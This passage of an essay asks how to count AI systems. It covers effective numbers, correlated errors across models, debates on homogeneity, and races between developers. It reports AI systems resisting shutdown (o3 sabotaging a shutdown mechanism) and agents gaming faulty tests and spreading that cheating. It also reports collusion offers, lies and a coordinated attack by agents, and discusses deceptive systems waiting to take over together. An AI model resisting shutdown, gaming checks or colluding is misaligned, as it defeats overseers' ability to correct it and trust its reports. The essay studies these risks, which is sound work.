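For lawsuits, Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action by an AI system to the person or company responsible for it. In the household story, this means finding out who was running the unclaimed Claude agent. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that did the harm. They think courts will need both, because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. To supply both, they propose an "algorithmic corporation", run by AI systems and owned by people. The legal scholar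 Jack Balkin has argued more narrowly that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. If he is right, thin identity is enough, and courts only need to count owners.

Arbel and colleagues explain the difficulty of thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose each twin is happy as long as *one* of them gets what she wants. Then Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both to deter either. So whether to treat the twins as one agent or two depends on what they want. This is hard to learn about AI systems from their behaviour, because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals.

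The same problem affects attempts to make shutdown acceptable to AI systems. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because some models had tried to avoid shutdown. This promise can reassure a system only if the preserved weights share its goals. If the system with goals is a single conversation, preserving the weights gives it no reason to accept shutdown.

There is a little evidence about which copies models try to protect. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend their self-concern to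 copies. But changes of wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons, so these results only weakly support that conclusion. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling AI systems to identify with a different unit, such as their weights or a single conversation, can change what they do as much as giving them different goals. Developers may therefore have some choice over which unit a system identifies with.

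### One economy, four counts

Suppose an economy runs on 1,000,000 AI instances. They use 4,000 fine-tunes, which belong to 12 model families made by 5 developers. These numbers and the shares below are invented.

| Developer | Share of all instances | Shares of its families |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20%, 12%, 8% |
| B | 30% | 15%, 10%, 5% |
| C | 15% | 10%, 5% |
| D | 10% | 6%, 4% |
| E | 5% | 3%, 2% |

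A million, 4,000, 12 and 5 are all correct answers to the question of how many AI systems there are. But a plain count gives E's smallest family the same importance as A's largest, which runs ten times as many instances. The effective number by size corrects for this:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here each *s* is one unit's share of the total, written as a fraction. The formula gives *n* if *n* units are all the same size, and a number close to 1 if one unit has nearly everything. Economists call the sum in the brackets the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration.

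The developers' squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025. They add up to 0.285, so the effective number of developers is 1 ÷ 0.285, or about 3.5. The twelve families' squared shares add up to 0.1148, so the effective number of families is about 8.7.

The result depends on where one draws the boundaries. Suppose A's three families descend from a single pretraining run. Someone interested in shared flaws should merge them into one family with 40% of all instances. The plain count falls only from 12 to 10, but the effective number drops from 8.7 to about 4.7.

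The formula also depends only on size. Two families that each hold half the market have an effective number of 2, even if both have the same fatal flaw. The figures in the table don't show who uses the instances, either. The renters might be fifty thousand competing firms or a single government.

### Counts from 2026

Real counts depend just as much on the choice of unit. Nobody knows how many AI agents are running, and *Autoreflection* points out that no deployed tool can count them all. The best available figures estimate how many could run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count one continuously running session as an agent. They base their estimate on forecasts of memory-chip shipments, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on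 frontier models, using memory shipped through 2027. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

The number of instances could therefore grow more than tenfold without any new chips, developers or owners. It can also grow faster than the hardware. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

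Actual populations are harder to sort into families. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) examined MoltBook, a social network with 171,700 registered AI agents. It searched the posts of 10,465 agents that had introduced themselves and found no recognisable label for about 65%. The largest labelled group, with 2,359 agents, mentioned OpenClaw, which is software for running agents, not a model. Another 1,014 mentioned Claude and 82 mentioned Gemini. Only about one introduction in eight pointed to a particular model family, and even those are weak evidence. Loi (2026) argues in *This Is So Claude!* that people may be able to recognise Claude's manner in a text, but another model or a human parodist can reproduce it.

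Published models are easier to count, although the totals still disagree. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, reported that it had more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 models in its Qwen line and that other people had made over 300,000 derivatives of them. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, about half as many, in its August report, which Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba may be including models published elsewhere.

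Most published models hardly matter in practice. Lambert and Brand (2026) studied about 1,500 mainline models that they regard as the foundation of the open ecosystem. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the most popular 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads. On a site with 2 million models, 1.5% would be 30,000. If all 30,000 were equally popular, the effective number of models by downloads would be about 30,500, but the true figure is surely far lower because popularity varies so much within that group. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one person may download a model and never run it while another runs it for thousands of customers.

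### Which unit each story needs

The Production Web requires many competing firms, which a large number of instances can't replace. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The invented economy above has as many instances, but these copies would all work for one company, so none would have to outbid the others to stay in business. For gradual disempowerment, too, the units to count are the firms and governments that decide whether to replace people.

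The measured-goals story needs many separate deployments, each with its own target and an owner who benefits from it. Its "millions" of systems could all be instances of one model and still be hard to reform, because someone would have to win over police forces, investors and lawmakers separately.

In the automation cascade, the accidental breakdown and the takeover require different ways of counting AI systems. For the breakdown, the unit is the family, weighted by how much essential work it does. If a single family ran most power grids and hospitals, one flaw could affect them all, even if many companies had fine-tuned their own versions. For the takeover, the unit is any group of systems that would act together against people. This group might be only part of a family, such as the instances with a malicious persona, or include several families.

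The captured-sensors story depends on what training rewarded. Buying an auditor from a rival developer would help only if the rival had trained it to pursue a goal other than clean reports.

The Flash Economy treats each DAO as one system, which is closest to a group of instances with a shared memory and bank account. A DAO could replace every model it runs on and still hold the same property and honour the same deals. It may have no legal owner to sue, and withdrawing one model would not stop it if it could switch to another.

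## Do many AI systems fail independently or together?

Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems will probably be alike, especially in whether they are aligned. The world could then be multipolar, with many firms and states owning powerful AI, but also homogeneous, with systems so similar that a fault in one would probably be present in all.

His argument is mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent one than to train their own. Some, such as a state that doesn't want to depend on a rival's AI, will still train their own, but they will probably imitate whatever has already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to build new ones, so each generation will tend to inherit the alignment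 of the last. More reckless developers will eventually afford something as good as the first advanced system, but by then the best systems will be much better.

One commenter compared AI to fighter planes, which were nearly all cloth-covered biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second, whichever side built them. Another replied that the Manhattan Project developed two kinds of atomic bomb at once because nobody knew which would work better. Both examples seem right, and they suggest that rivals copy a proven design but may develop more than one when none is proven.

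Hubinger drew four conclusions:

- Aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist at the same time.
- AI systems will find it easy to cooperate, so disasters caused by failed bargains between them are less likely.
- People probably won't get a warning shot, in which a deployed system does obvious harm by deceiving them, because deceptive systems can all wait and act together.
- The alignment of the first advanced system is critical, because later systems will probably share it.

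### Similar in what respect?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people who call AI systems homogeneous should say in what respect. He expected the systems to share algorithms but not fine-tuning data, since developers adapt them to very different tasks, and he thought alignment depends a lot on fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that this holds only until a system is general enough to do every task its owners want. After that, he argued, further training mostly determines which task it does, and a misaligned goal would survive.

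Shah also expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but as a result of people working to make them so. This kind of similarity is much more hopeful because it comes from finding and correcting mistakes instead of copying them.

He thought Hubinger's reasoning about easy cooperation would also apply to humans, who are built very much alike, perhaps more so than AI systems will be, and still fight. Even identical systems could conflict if each pursued its own interests or those of its own user. Hubinger accepted that aligned systems serving different people might bargain badly. He was more worried about bargaining between aligned and misaligned systems, but he didn't expect the two kinds to coexist.

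Shah also expected warning signs in the form of smaller deceptions long before a takeover, such as an AI system tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. A commenter replied that sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so a captain may get no warning even if discontent grows slowly. Shah agreed that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed, but he still expected smaller incidents first.

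### Shared errors

Researchers can test whether AI systems make the same mistakes much more easily than whether they share goals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one test, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second test, where most questions had ten choices, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

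Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The number of developers may therefore overstate the number of independent systems.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Sensible firms would agree to some extent, since some applicants were presumably unsuitable, but the gap is large.

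A simple formula converts correlation into an effective number of systems. A correlation of 0 means that one system's errors say nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. If *n* systems have an average correlation of *r*, then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of the systems' average error. If the systems are independent, their errors partly cancel out, and this variance is one system's variance divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, because each system shares some of its variation with the *n* − 1 others. The effective number is the number of independent systems whose average error would have the same variance.

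With 1,000 systems and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of systems is about 10. A million systems would also give about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Once there are more than a few dozen systems, reducing the correlation raises the effective number much more than adding systems does.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected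 on fewer than one. A majority vote of the nine was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model, while independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

Using models from different developers barely reduced the correlation, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. At a correlation of 0.39, even the twelve families in the previous section's invented economy would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones. People seem to be more varied. Kohli estimated that human panels of about the same size were equivalent to between 4 and 6 independent people. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found similarly little independence among models that interpret images, where 17 models from eight families were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters.

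Some correlations between AI systems' errors are misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But it defines an error as the difference between the forecast and what happened, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons.

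Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a more general problem. Two students who pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will look similar even if they have never met. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the correlations between language models shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative. (Garg also worked on the study of 350 models.)

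However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, because a question that all the models got wrong counted as hard. The correlation returned as they added more varied models. They also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some hidden variable could explain all the correlation. So the answers alone can't show whether models share a flaw or just find the same things difficult.

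In the automation cascade, the first breakdown is about equally bad whether the systems fail because of a shared flaw or because of an event, such as a war, that no current system can handle. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because buying AI from several developers could protect against one developer's mistake but not against such an event.

Crises may also make AI systems more likely to fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs, especially when the inputs were extreme. The cascade begins in extreme conditions, so tests on ordinary tasks may make systems look more independent than they would be in a crisis.

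Still, some models share fewer mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well two models' answers compressed together, since texts with similar structure compress better together. Models with less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The effect was modest, but groups of five models chosen using this measure made about a tenth fewer mistakes when they voted.

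This kind of selection could matter for the auditors in the captured-sensors story. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that when similar systems all make the same mistake, their agreement looks just like independent confirmation. A company that hired three AI auditors with the same blind spot might feel safer than it did with one.

### Shared goals

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models and found that those from different developers often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison made similarity too easy to find. It compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common, and it included no human answers. When they used a stricter comparison, much of the similarity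 disappeared, but not all.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and 16% mentioned a pickpocket. It is hard to say how surprising this is without knowing how many people would also choose a river.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that models tended to favor the same opinions on many topics, especially if they came from the same family. But sharing an opinion or a metaphor doesn't show that two systems would have the same goals if they had power.

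Experiments with fine-tuning are more relevant, because they change how models behave towards people. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested open-weight models with the kind of insecure-code training that had made GPT-4o hostile. Across two training runs, two models became misaligned both times, three only once, and six neither time. A developer who copied a rival's methods might therefore get a system with different alignment, which weakens Hubinger's argument from imitation. The evidence is limited, though, because a short course of bad training is very different from a whole training programme.

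*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some support to both Hubinger and Shah. Models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets became misaligned to different degrees, as Shah would expect. But on the two larger sets of test questions, 60% to 85% of the misaligned models showed a statistically significant correlation with the original model, so fine-tuning had not erased everything they started with.

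Hubinger's expectation that alignment passes from one generation to the next looks weaker. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated trade between AI agents and recorded how often models sent emails containing lies, manipulation or offers to collude. The rates varied more than four times as much between versions from one developer as between developers' averages. This ratio overstates the contrast, because averages vary less than the individual models behind them and some of the samples were small. Still, the results give little reason to think a developer's next model will be as honest as its last.

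Traits can also pass between models through training data. In 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a model told to be obsessed with cats produced lists of numbers with no reference to cats. Another model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. If this happened with harmful goals, developers who trained on one another's output could spread them without noticing. But it is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added parameters.

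### How cheating spreads

Even systems that behave well alone may fail together if they can see what others are doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program would always fail it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

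When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of every agent's work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated, mainly because the team's instructions said that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

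In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. This reduced cheating among the agents that then saw them, but 34% still cheated. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat by another AI agent than one written by the experimenters (48 of 84 cases, compared with 11). Bad behaviour may spread more easily between similar agents, although the experimenters' code may simply have looked less convincing.

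The cheating could also spread through large groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

This shows that the correlation between models' failures can change with how the models interact. The same agents can be fairly reliable when they work separately and almost all fail when they share their work. A developer who tested each one alone would miss the danger.

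But the agents did not seem to acquire a lasting goal. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely than others to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

Some models also resisted completely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A team that included such a model might stop cheating from spreading, which is a good reason to mix models from different developers. Which models to choose is less clear, because Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

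Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Christiano was not very worried about a single misbehaving system because he expected others to oppose or report it. These results suggest that others might do so, but that it helps a great deal if people have not already rewarded the misbehaviour.

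### Deliberate coordination

AI systems can copy the same cheat without agreeing on a plan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Only collusion requires the systems to work together against what people want. Shared errors could cause any of the three. For example, two trading programs with the same flaw might crash a market by accident. Two programs with opposite goals might also collude for a while because both profit.

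There is now evidence that AI agents sometimes coordinate. In the commerce simulation, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made many explicit offers to collude. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents running separately helped each other cheat on a test, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation summarised by Greenblatt (2026).

The July incident supports Hubinger's view that similar systems can cooperate easily, but it fits badly with his prediction about warnings, because the agents acted before they were strong enough to win. This is much closer to what Shah expected, although more capable systems might wait longer.

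How much the agents influenced one another is also uncertain. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the agents that joined were probably already trying to cheat, so the group may have encouraged existing behaviour. The paper found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

### One bad system or many at once

The effective number describes how the average behaves, but some stories need only one misaligned system and others need many at the same time. A simple common-cause model separates these cases. Suppose that each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of being misaligned. With probability *c*, a common cause decides the matter for all of them, so they are either all aligned or all misaligned. Otherwise, each system turns out one way or the other independently. Then

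chance that at least one is misaligned = c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

chance that all are misaligned = c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

In this model, the correlation between any two systems is exactly *c*, so the earlier formula also gives the effective number. The table uses ten systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned.

| Chance of a common cause (*c*) | Effective number | At least one misaligned | All ten misaligned |
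|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 21% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

On average, one system in ten is misaligned in every row, but the rows differ in whether the misaligned systems are spread across many possible worlds or concentrated in a few. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.8 makes it much less likely that any system is misaligned, but it raises the chance that all are misaligned from almost nothing to 8%. Even a *c* of 0.1 raises that chance to 1%.

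Nobody knows the right value of *c* for misalignment. The 0.39 in the table is Kohli's figure for mistakes about sentences, and there is no particular reason to expect the same correlation for goals. The value of *p* could also change if all developers used the same methods, because they could concentrate their safety work on them and make a shared failure less likely.

The model is also unrealistically all-or-nothing. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a smoother version for errors, in which each AI model has a hidden score that combines a factor common to all the models with its own noise, and makes an error if that score falls below a threshold. If ten systems each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, and their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.8, this approach gives about a 26% chance that at least one is misaligned but only about a 2% chance that all are.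 The risk of a universal failure therefore depends on how the common cause works as well as on how strong it is.

A takeover by one system that leaps ahead of the rest requires only one bad system, so homogeneity makes such a takeover less likely, other things being equal. The Flash Economy also requires only one bad system, but its DAOs share their bargaining software. They are therefore likely to be all safe or all dangerous, so there might be no safe DAO to resist a dangerous one.

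The takeover at the end of the automation cascade needs many misaligned systems at once, though not all of them. If the systems were independent, the chance of even six out of ten being misaligned would be about 0.015%, compared with 8% when *c* is 0.8. The initial breakdown could come from shared errors alone, or from a failure in data centres that many systems use. The captured-sensors story also needs many systems to fail, including auditors that should have caught the others.

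In the measured-goals story, AI systems fail together because people tell them all to improve flawed measures. This could happen even if police forces and investors bought their systems from ten unrelated developers. The Production Web and gradual disempowerment depend least on *c*, since both could happen even if every system faithfully served its owner.

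## How many rival developers does a race need, and how many are there?

Two developers could be enough for a race, even if every AI system served its owner faithfully. Suppose each developer most wants to race ahead while the other slows down, least wants to slow down alone, and would rather both slowed down than both raced. Racing then looks better to each whatever the other does, so both race and get a result neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies after more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The employees asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, because competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone.

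More rivals make it harder to escape the dilemma by agreement. Two developers form one pair that must watch each other, five form 10 pairs and twenty form 190. Each new developer is also one more that might cheat. If each had a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, an agreement would hold 81% of the time with two developers, 59% with five and 12% with twenty. The 90% is invented, and real developers would influence one another, but large groups would probably still keep agreements less often.

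### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Abandoning safety adds at most one point to a team's score, so the race depends mostly on capability when µ is large and mostly on how much safety teams give up when µ is small.

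A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

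s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the safety that each team chooses.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
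|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger in every row. Knowledge of capabilities increases it too, because a team that knows it is weak has a good reason to take more risk. When all the capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake, and its safety equals its lead divided by *e*. Teams in third place and below don't affect this choice. Extra teams then matter only because a larger field tends to have a closer runner-up, so two evenly matched developers could be more dangerous than ten with a clear leader.

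Extra teams can even reduce the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of a disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

AI developers are probably somewhere between the second and third rows, because they can test one another's released models but not the unreleased ones. The model fits less well in assuming that one team wins and only that team's safety matters. That assumption suits a unipolar takeover better than the stories by Christiano and Critch, where firms compete for years and a careless developer in fifth place could also do harm. The model's teams also choose only once, so they cannot later reward a rival's restraint or punish its cheating.

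### How many firms can keep a bargain?

In a standard economic model of repeated competition, *n* identical firms sell the same product. Customers buy from the firm with the lowest price, and firms tied for the lowest price share them equally. The firms agree on a high price that earns a total profit of *P* in each period, so each gets *P* ÷ *n*. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost all of *P* for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and no firm makes a profit again.

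Suppose each firm gives the next period's profit a weight *d*, between 0 and 1, compared with this period's. Keeping the agreement is then worth

(P ÷ n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = P ÷ (n × (1 − d))

Cheating is worth *P*. Keeping the agreement therefore pays as long as *n* × (1 − *d*) is no more than 1, which means

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

The weight must be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty.

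A period is the time it takes to catch a cheat, so the weight *d* depends on how quickly cheating is detected as well as on how patient firms are. For example, firms might value profits 10% less for each year they have to wait, in a market with a 30% chance of disappearing each year. If catching a cheat takes a year, *d* is 0.63 and only two firms can keep an agreement. If it takes three months, *d* is about 0.89 and nine can. Quicker detection might therefore help more than having fewer firms.

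AI development differs from this market in ways that mostly make agreement harder. Retaliation works only if the other developers can still catch up. A developer that cheated might gain a permanent lead worth far more than one period's profit, and then even very patient rivals could not keep the agreement. A secret training run is also harder to notice than a lower price. The textbook firms are identical, whereas a leading AI developer might be glad to freeze everyone's position and the one in fourth place might not.

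A firm that cheats on a price-fixing agreement has only retaliation to fear, but an AI disaster would also hurt the developer that caused it. A developer that was sure racing would end in disaster would have no reason to cheat on an agreement not to race, and would mainly need reassurance that the others shared that belief. So developers' beliefs about the danger could matter as much as their number.

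### Counting the frontier

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, found that the number of developers at what it calls the economic frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A developer is on this frontier if it offers a model with the best quality available at its price. The frontier can therefore include a cheap model of middling quality, so fewer than eight developers may be able to build the most capable systems. A place on the frontier usually lasts only a few months, which suggests strong competition. The OECD also counted all developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding, and their number rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

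The frontier can also be defined by time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A cutoff of three months behind the best model might therefore include only American companies, while a cutoff of one year would include Chinese ones too. Some leads last only weeks. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it by May 5, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

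Lawyers and politicians have also singled out groups of developers. A lawsuit described in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) treats those four companies as the chief rivals in AI. Later in September, the White House persuaded the same four and Meta, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, to sign an AI safety accord (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, which calls SpaceXAI by its older name, xAI). The last column below gives the weight the price model would require for an agreement among that many equals.

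| Who counts as a rival | Number | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that develop nearly all leading models | 2 | 0.5 |
| Companies in the lawsuit | 4 | 0.75 |
| Model developers that signed the accord with Nvidia | 5 | 0.8 |
| Developers at the OECD's economic frontier | 8 | 0.88 |
| All language-model developers in the OECD's count | 47 | 0.98 |

Judged by company valuations, the race may have fewer rivals, perhaps only two. In late September, Anthropic was hoping for a valuation above $2 trillion in its stock market listing, and OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Google's AI work has no separate valuation to compare with these.

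Developers also share investors. Google has long owned part of Anthropic, so counting those two as one would reduce the lawsuit's four rivals to three. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An investor with a minority stake can't order a company to stop training, so it would go too far to count every pair with a common investor as one developer, which could reduce the four to one. But an investor that owns part of several developers has less reason to care which of them wins. In the racing model, shared investors probably lower the enmity between teams more than the number of teams.

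### Can rivals agree to slow down?

A proposal in the autumn of 2026 tested whether such a small group could coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. This step matters most for keeping an agreement, because inspectors inside a company could notice cheating long before it showed up in a new model.

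On September 12, the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, arguing that an agreement to slow down was illegal and would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite, as an early sign of coordination, a July statement in which senior employees said that competition kept companies from slowing down alone. Public support for a rival's essay seems very different from a deal with dates and limits, but the suit could still discourage companies from making one.

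Three months before the suit, Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why such a deal would be risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause could look like one. A developer that pauses alone faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. Developers could also each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell them when to pause. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

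Felstead's most troubling point is that the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that competitors had made an agreement. In the price model, inspections raise the number of firms that can keep a bargain, but by Felstead's argument they also make that bargain easier to prosecute.

Safety may not be a legal defense, either. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. A court might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

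Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that they need not wait for one. Felstead suggests that the antitrust authorities publish guidance, or that Congress require developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds, since companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. He opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is also wary of letting the industry police itself, and points out that the company calling for a slowdown is winning the race. This suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a freeze would suit the leader best. A law with public thresholds would reduce this problem, since the leader would probably cross them first.

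The September 29 accord did little to settle the matter. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but the one-page text is deliberately light, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Basu reports no limit on the pace of development. Trump had already rejected calls for regulation.

### Slowing down alone
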